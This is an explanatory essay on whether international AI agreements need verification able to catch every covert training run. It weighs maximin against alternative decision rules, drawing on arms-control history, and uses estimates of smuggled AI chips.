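# Worst-case detection standards for international AI agreements and their costs

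## What a verification standard specifies

A verification standard is the test a government uses to judge whether it could catch another party cheating on an agreement soon enough to matter. Such standards developed around nuclear arms control, and researchers now debate which one would suit an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Some people hold that an agreement limiting AI development is safe only if verification would detect every secret attempt to build a leading system. They argue that any one attempt might give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals before they can respond. This is the worst-case standard, and it differs from the standards governments have used so far.

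### An agreement between two rivals

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, and to let the other side monitor it. An undeclared run above that amount is a breach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control, uses this kind of agreement as a deliberately demanding test case. Both sides keep developing AI with no cap on what they may build, and each gains some warning of what the other is doing.

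A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A program passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model's output improves. Developers do this on AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic involved. They install the chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. A run's "compute", the computing power it uses, is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time.

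A compute threshold is a set value of that total. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that speed, 40,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 72 days, and 10,000 would need more than nine months. Because states own a mix of older and newer chips, analysts often measure a stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

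Compute is attractive to monitor because it is physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states can place verifiable controls on hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. A large training run also needs electricity and coordination, and as Daley notes, it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But a compute threshold is only a proxy for what the parties care about. Better algorithms may let a run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch, and extra computation when a model is used can add abilities without a new training run. Scher and Thiergart also warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a cheater might split a large run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Partly for this reason,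 they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers.

Here, "covert run" means a large training run, or a comparable research effort, that a state hides from the other parties in breach of the agreement.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Public argument about treaties tends to treat three activities as one, although they fail in different ways. One of these, monitoring, is the collection of evidence. States can do some monitoring without cooperation by using satellites, radar and electronic surveillance from outside each other's territory. Arms controllers call these methods national technical means. Other monitoring requires the host's consent. In Daley's version of the agreement, laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat compares these records with chip inventories. If the evidence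 suggests a breach, the secretariat requests managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect unrelated secrets.

Verification is the judgment of whether that evidence shows compliance. Harack and colleagues call the state under examination the Prover and the state that examines it the Verifier; under the example agreement, each rival is both. The Prover has the awkward task of showing that something did not happen. In one method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the Prover keeps a register of what a data center's chips did, lets the Verifier check it, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Someone must still decide whether the number is small enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, describes this stage as essentially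 political, because the evidence will almost certainly contain uncertainties that analysts cannot resolve.

Enforcement is what a state does after concluding that the other side cheated, such as demanding an explanation, suspending trade, building up its own forces or leaving the treaty. During the Cold War, many American critics thought enforcement was the weak point of arms control. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that Washington had failed since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations, so on-site inspection without penalties would change little. The same applies to AI, because detecting every covert run protects nobody if the cheated state cannot respond effectively. Any detection standard therefore assumes some response.

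### The four quantities

To say that an agreement is "verifiable" is to say very little until someone supplies four numbers:

- The smallest detectable violation is the least amount of hidden computing power or training that the regime undertakes to find, for instance an undeclared run of 10^26 operations.
- The detection probability is the chance of finding a violation of that size within a stated time.
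- The time allowed has to fit inside the response window, which runs from the start of the violation to the point after which the other side can no longer answer it.
- The tolerated false-alarm rate is the chance of a signal of violation where none has occurred.

Changing one of these can greatly change the scale of inspection required. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, calculated what it would take to check that none of Starlink's 7,852 satellites in steady operation conceals a nuclear warhead. In one design, it takes 69 inspecting spacecraft to have a 90% chance of finding a single warhead within five years. Inspecting a random tenth of the constellation takes 17, and gives a party that hides five warheads a 37% risk of discovery. A simple calculation roughly reproduces the 37%. Each warhead has a one-in-ten chance of falling in the sample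 and about a 90% chance of discovery if it does, so all five escape discovery with probability 0.91^5, or about 62%. Whether a 37% risk is enough depends on what the hider stands to gain and lose, and on what four undiscovered warheads could do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has worked with all four numbers for decades. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The smallest violation they plan around is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a bomb. The time allowed follows from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency's 2001 safeguards glossary sets these goals for states in which it has not yet concluded that undeclared material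 and activities are absent:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

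For nuclear material accounting, the same glossary gives 90% as a "high" detection probability and 20% as a "low" one. It puts the false-alarm probability at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate.

The conversion times are cautious because they assume that the cheating state has already built the facilities it needs, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. But the detection goals can be loose. The agency estimates that a state that seized plutonium metal could have weapon components in ten days, yet the detection goal is a month.

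The four numbers also constrain one another, as an example with plutonium shows. Inspectors compare the amount a plant should hold with the amount they measure. Suppose the measurement error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors raise an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds 1.645σ. If a state has removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is then Φ(8/σ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches 90% only if 8/σ is at least 2.93, so σ can be no more than about 2.7 kg. In a big plant where σ is 8 kg, the same rule detects the removal about 26% of the time. Inspectors could raise that to 90% by lowering the alarm level, but they would then raise an alarm in about 61% of the periods in which nothing was missing.

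The smallest violation that an accounting system can detect with 90% probability and a 5% false alarm rate is about three times its measurement error, whether it measures kilograms or chip-hours. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold can't be applied to AI in the same way, because it is based on the physics and manufacture of bombs, which change slowly. Nobody has a comparable figure for the amount of training that makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms will lower that amount, whatever it is.

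The percentages apply only to material that a state has declared. A covert run in an unknown building is more like a secret enrichment plant than a theft from a known store. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older IAEA system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though states abandoned the weapon programs involved, or others discovered them, before they produced a weapon. Baker knew of no major failure by the stronger system that followed, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA says in its 2022 glossary that absolute assurance is not possible and that it seeks to provide "credible assurances".

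### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

People have long debated how credible verification needs to be. The preface to a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) assumed that total certainty is impossible and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. American officials had by then been arguing about this for more than a decade.

In the 1970s, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. According to the Congressional Research Service, they believed that the Soviet Union might violate a treaty even without gaining a military advantage, and that the United States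 would be harmed politically if it ignored such violations. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller violations that called for a political response.

Critics outside government went further. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the older assumption that clandestine advantages would be too small to matter, and cited a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-25, as a militarily serious violation. Since the critics knew about the missile, the example is better evidence of how the Soviet Union behaved than of what monitoring could detect.

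The two words became closer in meaning once the Reagan administration had its own treaty to defend. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, had to persuade the Senate that it was verifiable. Nitze said in a speech that the United States wanted to be sure that the Soviets had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if they did, "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". A copy of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

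Nitze acknowledged that this did not rule out a hidden missile. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of that, and the administration did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. He argued that the gap was tolerable because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing, and a force without those things would decay. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported that Nitze made the same case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Senator Jesse Helms replied that, by one intelligence estimate, the Soviets might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 they had declared. Nitze answered that the Soviet figures fell on the whole within the range of American estimates. This left the size of any hidden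 stock open, but the case for the treaty did not depend on its being zero.

The same test appears in more recent debates. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the aim as timely detection of militarily significant violations, and adds that verification can reduce military planners' worst-case estimates of the other side. On this view, even imperfect monitoring is useful. Judgments about motive matter too. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, told senators that a new arms treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

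A worst-case standard keeps Nitze's demand for detection in time but treats every violation as significant. The Reagan administration also wanted to find small breaches, but its reasons were political and it could tolerate missing one. Under a worst-case standard, a single missed run counts as a lost contest, so verifiers must be able to detect even the smallest run the agreement forbids. They also have less time to do so. Daley observes that finding a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. There is also no obvious level short of certainty at which to set the required probability of detection.

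Nitze's argument may fit AI badly. A hidden missile loses value without visible flight tests, whereas developers can test a model inside the data center where they trained it. This difference falls far short of showing that each covert training run would be decisive. A worst-case standard assumes that each would be, much like maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how probable that outcome is.

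## The maximin argument for assuming the worst

A government can apply maximin without estimating probabilities, because it only has to rank the possible outcomes from bad to good and compare the worst one under each option.

The table below applies the maximin rule to a government deciding whether to join an AI agreement with a rival. The scores are invented, and 0 means defeat by a rival with a decisive advantage. They reflect the beliefs of a supporter of the worst-case standard, who thinks that a state outside any agreement could match whatever its rival built, that moderate verification might miss a covert training run, and that very strict verification would not.

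| Option | Rival does not seek a decisive advantage | Rival seeks one | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 (costly race) | 20 (harder race) | 20 |
| Agreement with moderate verification | 80 (cheap, mostly calm peace) | 0 (missed run, then defeat) | 0 |
| Agreement with very strict verification | 60 (peace with intrusive inspection) | 50 (run caught in time) | 50 |

Maximin selects the agreement with very strict verification. If the rival rejects that, maximin selects no agreement, because a harder race (20) is better than defeat (0). The worst-case standard therefore ranks a moderately verified agreement below no agreement. This ranking doesn't depend on the 80 points that a moderate agreement would bring if the rival complied, or on whether the chance of missing a run is one in two or one in a million.

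Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A covert run might give the state that makes it a decisive advantage.
2. The other side's loss would be irreversible.
3. Nobody can estimate the probability that this will happen.
4. Verification must therefore protect against it, whatever its likelihood.

Maximin connects the first three statements to the fourth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a milder form of this reasoning. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It justifies these low limits on the grounds that nobody knows how large a dangerous run has to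 be, and that setting the limits too high could be disastrous.

### Testing the premises

The premise that a covert run might be decisive is easy to accept if "might" means only that nobody can rule it out. But the worst-case standard applies that premise to every forbidden run, including the smallest. At the speed used earlier for an H100, 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10^24 operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can download either model. With the methods of 2025, a hidden run just over the limit would probably have produced a weaker model than the ones the other side could download for free. Better algorithms will allow a run of that size to produce a stronger model, perhaps a much stronger one. The premise may therefore become true of small runs, but judging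 whether it has requires evidence about what hidden projects can achieve.

Irreversibility does give a reason for caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. When a decision-maker is uncertain now but may learn more later, options that can be undone deserve some extra value. Someone who leaves a rain forest standing can still cut it down next year, but cutting it down rules out every other use of it. This extra value is finite, though, so it doesn't justify ignoring probability.

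It is also unclear which choice about AI is irreversible. A government can leave a disappointing agreement, or ask for stronger inspections once it has seen how the first ones work. Refusing an agreement may be harder to undo. A superintelligence built in an open race would be as permanent as one built in secret, and Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of hardware and faster feedback in AI research could make monitoring impractical if states wait.

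When nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that such uncertainty is real and that AI may be a case of it. He borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be persuaded to estimate the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the estimate. An estimate of the chance that a rival will cheat, escape detection and win might be little better.

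But Sunstein also describes "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. Covert runs seem closer to this. Analysts can estimate how many chips are missing from an inventory and how many a hidden site could power, and moderate verification would narrow the range. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are rough judgments about AI in general, not about a rival's secret project, but they show that people who work on the subject are willing to discuss its probabilities.

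Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because maximin is not the only rule that works without probabilities. Under the minimax regret rule, a chooser works out how far each option could fall short of the best alternative, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table, if the rival has refused strict verification, a government that stays out and then finds its rival harmless has lost 40 points by its choice (80 minus 40). One that signs a moderate agreement and is cheated has lost only 20 (20 minus 0), so under this rule it should sign. If defeat scores −1,000 instead of 0, the possible regret from signing rises to 1,020, and the government should stay out. The choice under minimax regret therefore depends on how much worse defeat is than a long race, which the three premises do not settle.

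Supporters of precaution disagree about whether to use maximin or minimax regret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Sven Ove Hansson defends maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case.

### When maximin is reasonable

The best-known defense of maximin comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should choose by maximin. He did not recommend the rule for general use. In passages that Sunstein quotes, he calls it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and gives three conditions that make it plausible:

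- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold to a high degree.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, applied these conditions to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is certain. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argues that a core version of the principle is not vacuous, extreme or irrational, as critics charge, if governments use it only where Rawls's conditions hold. In a 2006 essay, he illustrated the intuition with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second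 is plainly the sensible choice.

Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions reasonably well. Some possible outcomes were catastrophic, and the probabilities of abrupt change were unknown. The gains from continuing to emit were also small by comparison, since a common estimate put the cost of stabilizing emissions at 2% of world production. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said this would delay the doubling of Americans' income per head from 2060 to 2062.

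The 2006 essay added a fourth condition, that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, finds that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept some such limit, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster allows less evidence to suffice as the possible harm grows, but only once a threat has passed a minimum test of plausibility. The fear that 5G networks will ruin people's health fails this test, however terrible the imagined harm.

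Drawing the line is difficult when the evidence is doubtful. Hopster gives the example of a model, which may be inadequate, in which the West Antarctic ice sheet has an 18% chance of starting to collapse by 2050. Someone has to decide how much doubts about the model should count against the 18%. An intelligence agency's estimate of a rival's hidden computing power would raise the same problem.

AI agreements meet some of these conditions better than others. A government could hardly accept defeat by a rival with a decisive advantage. Reliable probabilities are scarce. Whether the threat is realistic depends on the size of the training run.

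The condition about gains fits worst. A moderate agreement could warn each side of the other's progress and reduce the pressure to race, and people who think the race itself could end in human extinction can't regard that as a small benefit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition more generously, so that it holds when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This would help the case for maximin if defeat were the only such outcome, but an open race might also lead to one. The condition also assumes that the chooser has an option with a guaranteed and acceptable minimum, as Rawls's imagined chooser does. A government negotiating over AI probably doesn't have one.

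Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, think that Rawls's reasoning cannot be applied to real policy. In Rawls's thought experiment, one representative person faces two well-defined options, and the ignorance is part of the setup. Climate policy has many decision-makers and vaguely defined options, and the precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Arms control is similar. A government may sign a treaty that its successor abandons, verification comes in many degrees, and a rival's behavior depends partly on what the other side demands.

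### Remote dangers and forbidden options

The economist Harsanyi (1975) gave what is still the standard objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Someone in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, a person who lived by the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

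Harsanyi argued that maximin fails because it lets an event determine the whole decision, however unlikely that event is. A moderate agreement is in the same position as the Chicago job in his example. Under maximin, cutting the chance of a missed run from 10% to 0.1% does not make the agreement more acceptable.

Defenders of maximin can reply that the example breaks Rawls's conditions, because air accident rates are known and the traveler cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi answered that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where it recommends nearly the same thing as maximizing expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. On this view, maximin is either redundant or wrong. Hopster offers the defenders' best response, which is that expected utility can't be calculated without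 probabilities. Cost-benefit analysis should guide decisions where the evidence is clear, and precaution should guide them where the evidence is unclear but the danger is real.

Harsanyi's objection is decisive against a standard that applies however unlikely the threat is, since even Gardiner and Hopster would first ask whether the threat is credible. But strict verification can be defended without maximin. Scher and colleagues reach very strict conclusions using probabilities. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and point out that societies take stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

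Sunstein (2002) made a different objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He argued that a strong rule of precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power avoids the risk of a reactor accident but may increase coal burning and therefore warming. A proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water raised the same difficulty. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new limit might save as few as six lives a year while costing over $200 million, and by one disputed estimate, spending that much could cause up to 30 deaths by making people poorer. In Sunstein's view, people think the rule gives guidance because they consider only one of the dangers.

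This mistake is easy to make with an AI agreement because every option could end in catastrophe, so a government that rules out all such options has none left. If it signs, a covert run could go undetected. If it refuses, the race stays open, and a rival might win or a developer might lose control of its system. Very strict verification also carries risks. Scher and colleagues list several for their draft, including leaks of sensitive information and new openings for authoritarian power.

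Gardiner answers that many critics of the precautionary principle are arguing that the conditions for using it do not hold, which is not an objection to the principle itself. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose account Hopster follows, adds a rule of proportionality, under which a precaution must not be worse than the danger it addresses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also found that governments had repeatedly acted too late against serious harms, while supposed cases of excessive precaution were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin. These replies support a moderate form of precaution, but they give less support to the worst-case standard, because rejecting an agreement with a nuclear-armed rival has far more serious consequences than requiring a warning label.

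Sunstein's later work is more sympathetic to maximin, within limits. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still calls it a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His 2024 paper warns against eliminating the worst case where doing so would impose high costs, sacrifice large benefits or create uncertain risks.

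Worst-case reasoning also appears in US security policy. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney used it in November 2001, when officials feared that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney argued that if there was a 1% chance of this, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

Unlike maximin, this doctrine has a threshold, so its followers may ignore a one-in-a-million danger. This resembles Gardiner's limit to realistic threats. Above the threshold it behaves like maximin, so a 1% danger and a 90% danger call for the same response. A large response to a 1% chance of nuclear terrorism may well be right, but an ordinary calculation of expected harm would already support one. The doctrine treats that 1% chance as a certainty, which multiplies the expected harm by a hundred.

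The doctrine also gives contradictory advice when two dangers call for opposite actions. Suppose there is at least a 1% chance that a rival wins through a covert run under an agreement, and at least a 1% chance that it wins an open race without one. If the government treats the covert run as certain, it should refuse to sign, but if it treats defeat in the open race as certain, it should sign. Critics often cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of the harm the doctrine can do. American leaders acted on the danger of weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist, and gave too little weight to the dangers of the war itself.

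### When every option has the same worst outcome

The payoff table at the start of this section rested on two generous assumptions. It supposed that a state outside any agreement could not suffer defeat, and that very strict verification could not fail. A rival that is free to train openly, with all of its chips, might also gain a decisive advantage. And no inspection system, the IAEA's included, offers absolute assurance. The corrected table looks like this:

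| Option | Rival does not seek a decisive advantage | Rival seeks one and fails | Rival seeks one and wins | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate verification | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Very strict verification | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

All three options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. They tie whatever the particular scores, as long as defeat is possible under every option and nothing is worse than defeat. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so a system that misses one run in a thousand ties with one that misses half of them. If extinction is worse than defeat and could follow from either an open race or a covert run, the options tie at extinction instead.

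A supporter of strict verification could use Gardiner's limit to break the tie. If the chance of failure under very strict verification is too small to count as realistic, the 0 drops out of that row and strict verification has the best worst case. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't change the other two rows, so when the rival has rejected strict verification, maximin still gives no reason to prefer no agreement to a moderate one.

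Another way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. Harsanyi notes that Rawls used this kind of tie-break for societies, comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off are equally well off. In the table, this puts strict verification first (50), the moderate agreement second (30) and no agreement last (20). However, the tie-break still ignores probability, and *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) uses a climate example to show that this can lead to very bad choices.

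In the example, a policy of unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a benefit worth 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of the same disaster to 1%, but its other outcome is worth 0. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because both have a worst outcome of −10,000. Comparing the next-worst outcomes, 500 and 0, favors unrestricted industry, even though that policy makes disaster five times as likely.

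Buchak proposes a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the rest. It takes the value of the worse outcome and adds the improvement that the better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility, which is −25 for unrestricted industry and −100 for precaution. A cautious person might use r(p) = p^2.5, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes about 12% of the total weight. Precaution then scores higher, at about −248 compared with −764 for unrestricted industry.

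Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of a good outcome, but the same paper contains perhaps the best argument for caution by governments. Buchak argues that people who make decisions for others without knowing their attitude to risk should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. For example, a driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. A government choosing an AI policy acts for millions of people who have not agreed to risk defeat or extinction. It should therefore give those outcomes a lot of weight, while still considering how likely each policy makes them.

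*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes placing extra weight on bad outcomes from ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if unknown probabilities were unfavorable. The worst-case argument relies on ambiguity aversion when it appeals to the lack of estimates. But a government that reasons this way has to do so for every option. If it assumes that a rival would probably cheat successfully under an agreement, it should be equally pessimistic about its own chances in an open race.

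To justify refusing a moderate agreement, a defender of the worst-case standard needs another premise, usually that an agreement slows only the honest party. On this view, a state that keeps its promises falls behind while the cheat carries on, so signing makes defeat more likely than racing would. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An honest state whose partner cheated undetected would be in a similar position, except that the partner would have to hide its chips, staff and electricity use.

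This premise does not support refusal under strict maximin, because making defeat more likely does not make it worse. A strict maximin argument has to claim that defeat is impossible without an agreement, which is hard to believe of a race between two states of roughly equal strength. The premise does support refusal under a rule like Buchak's. But it is a claim about which of two probabilities is larger, so a defender who relies on it can no longer say that the probabilities are unknowable.

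The plausibility of the premise depends on what the agreement restricts. Under the agreement described earlier, in which both sides declare their large runs but face no cap, the honest party can build about as fast as before, though it could still lose through misplaced trust or leaked secrets. The MIRI draft would stop an honest party at 10^24 operations, so the premise is more plausible there. Even then, the cheat could use only the chips it managed to hide, whereas without the agreement it could have used all of them.

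## How much a hidden AI project could achieve

Whether a covert AI project could be decisive depends on how many AI chips a state could hide, how fast its researchers could make progress with them, and what the state could do with the resulting models. Analysts have published estimates of the number of chips, but assessments of the other two factors depend much more on judgment.

### How many chips a state could hide

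The best evidence comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have still obtained many. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), a report by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. That was about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

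Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. Its researchers first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had come to light, with a median of 25%. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000. The second method worked from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each one handled, and gave a median of 700,000.

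The two results are close enough to suggest the order of magnitude is right. Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended CNAS's work to cover 2025.

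A Chinese government that joined an agreement could declare smuggled chips along with the rest, because reselling them is legal inside China and some of the buyers are ordinary companies. Many orders were also small. One dealer told reporters that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, so a government that wanted a large covert run would have to gather such chips together or link many sites. The smuggling record does show that outsiders' estimates can be very imprecise. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, so an inspector who checked a Chinese register against that estimate alone could overlook several hundred thousand missing chips. A government may also help the smugglers. The Romanian news report *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help Chinese companies obtain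 advanced chips.

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has tried to estimate directly what a state could hide from an agreement. Its model is part of *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them into data centers that both can inspect.

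The model assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that China carries out the diversion and the United States carries out the plan competently. On those assumptions, the group gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, without accounting for the chance that someone finds the chips later. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000. Members of the group disagreed about the model while writing it, and they describe their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

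An author at MIRI, which published the draft treaty, has guessed at a lower range.

| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million (median 660,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 194,000–1.3 million (central estimate 452,000) |
| AI Futures Project | Hidden by China when an agreement starts in 2029 | About 200,000–2.8 million (median 1.5 million) |
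| MIRI author | Left unmonitored | 10,000–500,000 |

The AI Futures Project's percentages may be too low. Smugglers had already moved about 3% of the world's stock by the end of 2025, which is twice the top of the group's interval. The comparison is a little unfair, because the United States was enforcing its export controls without China's help and could not inspect Chinese data centers. The world's stock is also growing so fast that the 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be only a third of 1% of the total in the 2029 scenario. But the group's estimate assumes competent enforcement, so a cautious government should ask how well its own officials have enforced such rules so far.

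All these figures concern China. The Chinese government would want to know how many chips the United States could hide, and that number could be larger. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, while American companies owned most of the rest. If each country hid the same share of its chips, the American project would be several times the size of the Chinese one.

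### From chips to research

At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 hidden H100s would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days and one of 10^27 in about two months. A state with that many chips could break almost any limit now under discussion.

A hidden project could break a limit more easily than it could get ahead of the open developers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, 200 times the hidden project's 500,000. If the open developers pooled those chips, they could do the hidden project's two-month run in about seven hours.

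The final training run is also only part of the work. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model for $5.576 million. Allen pointed out in *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee that this sum covered only the last, successful run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning, and the computing power needed to use the model. Many people had wrongly taken the sum as proof that a small budget was enough. The figure assumes $2 per chip-hour, so the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips could supply in 12 days. A covert project could easily repeat a run of that size, but working out what to run is the expensive part, and a project that wants to overtake everyone else can't copy that from others.

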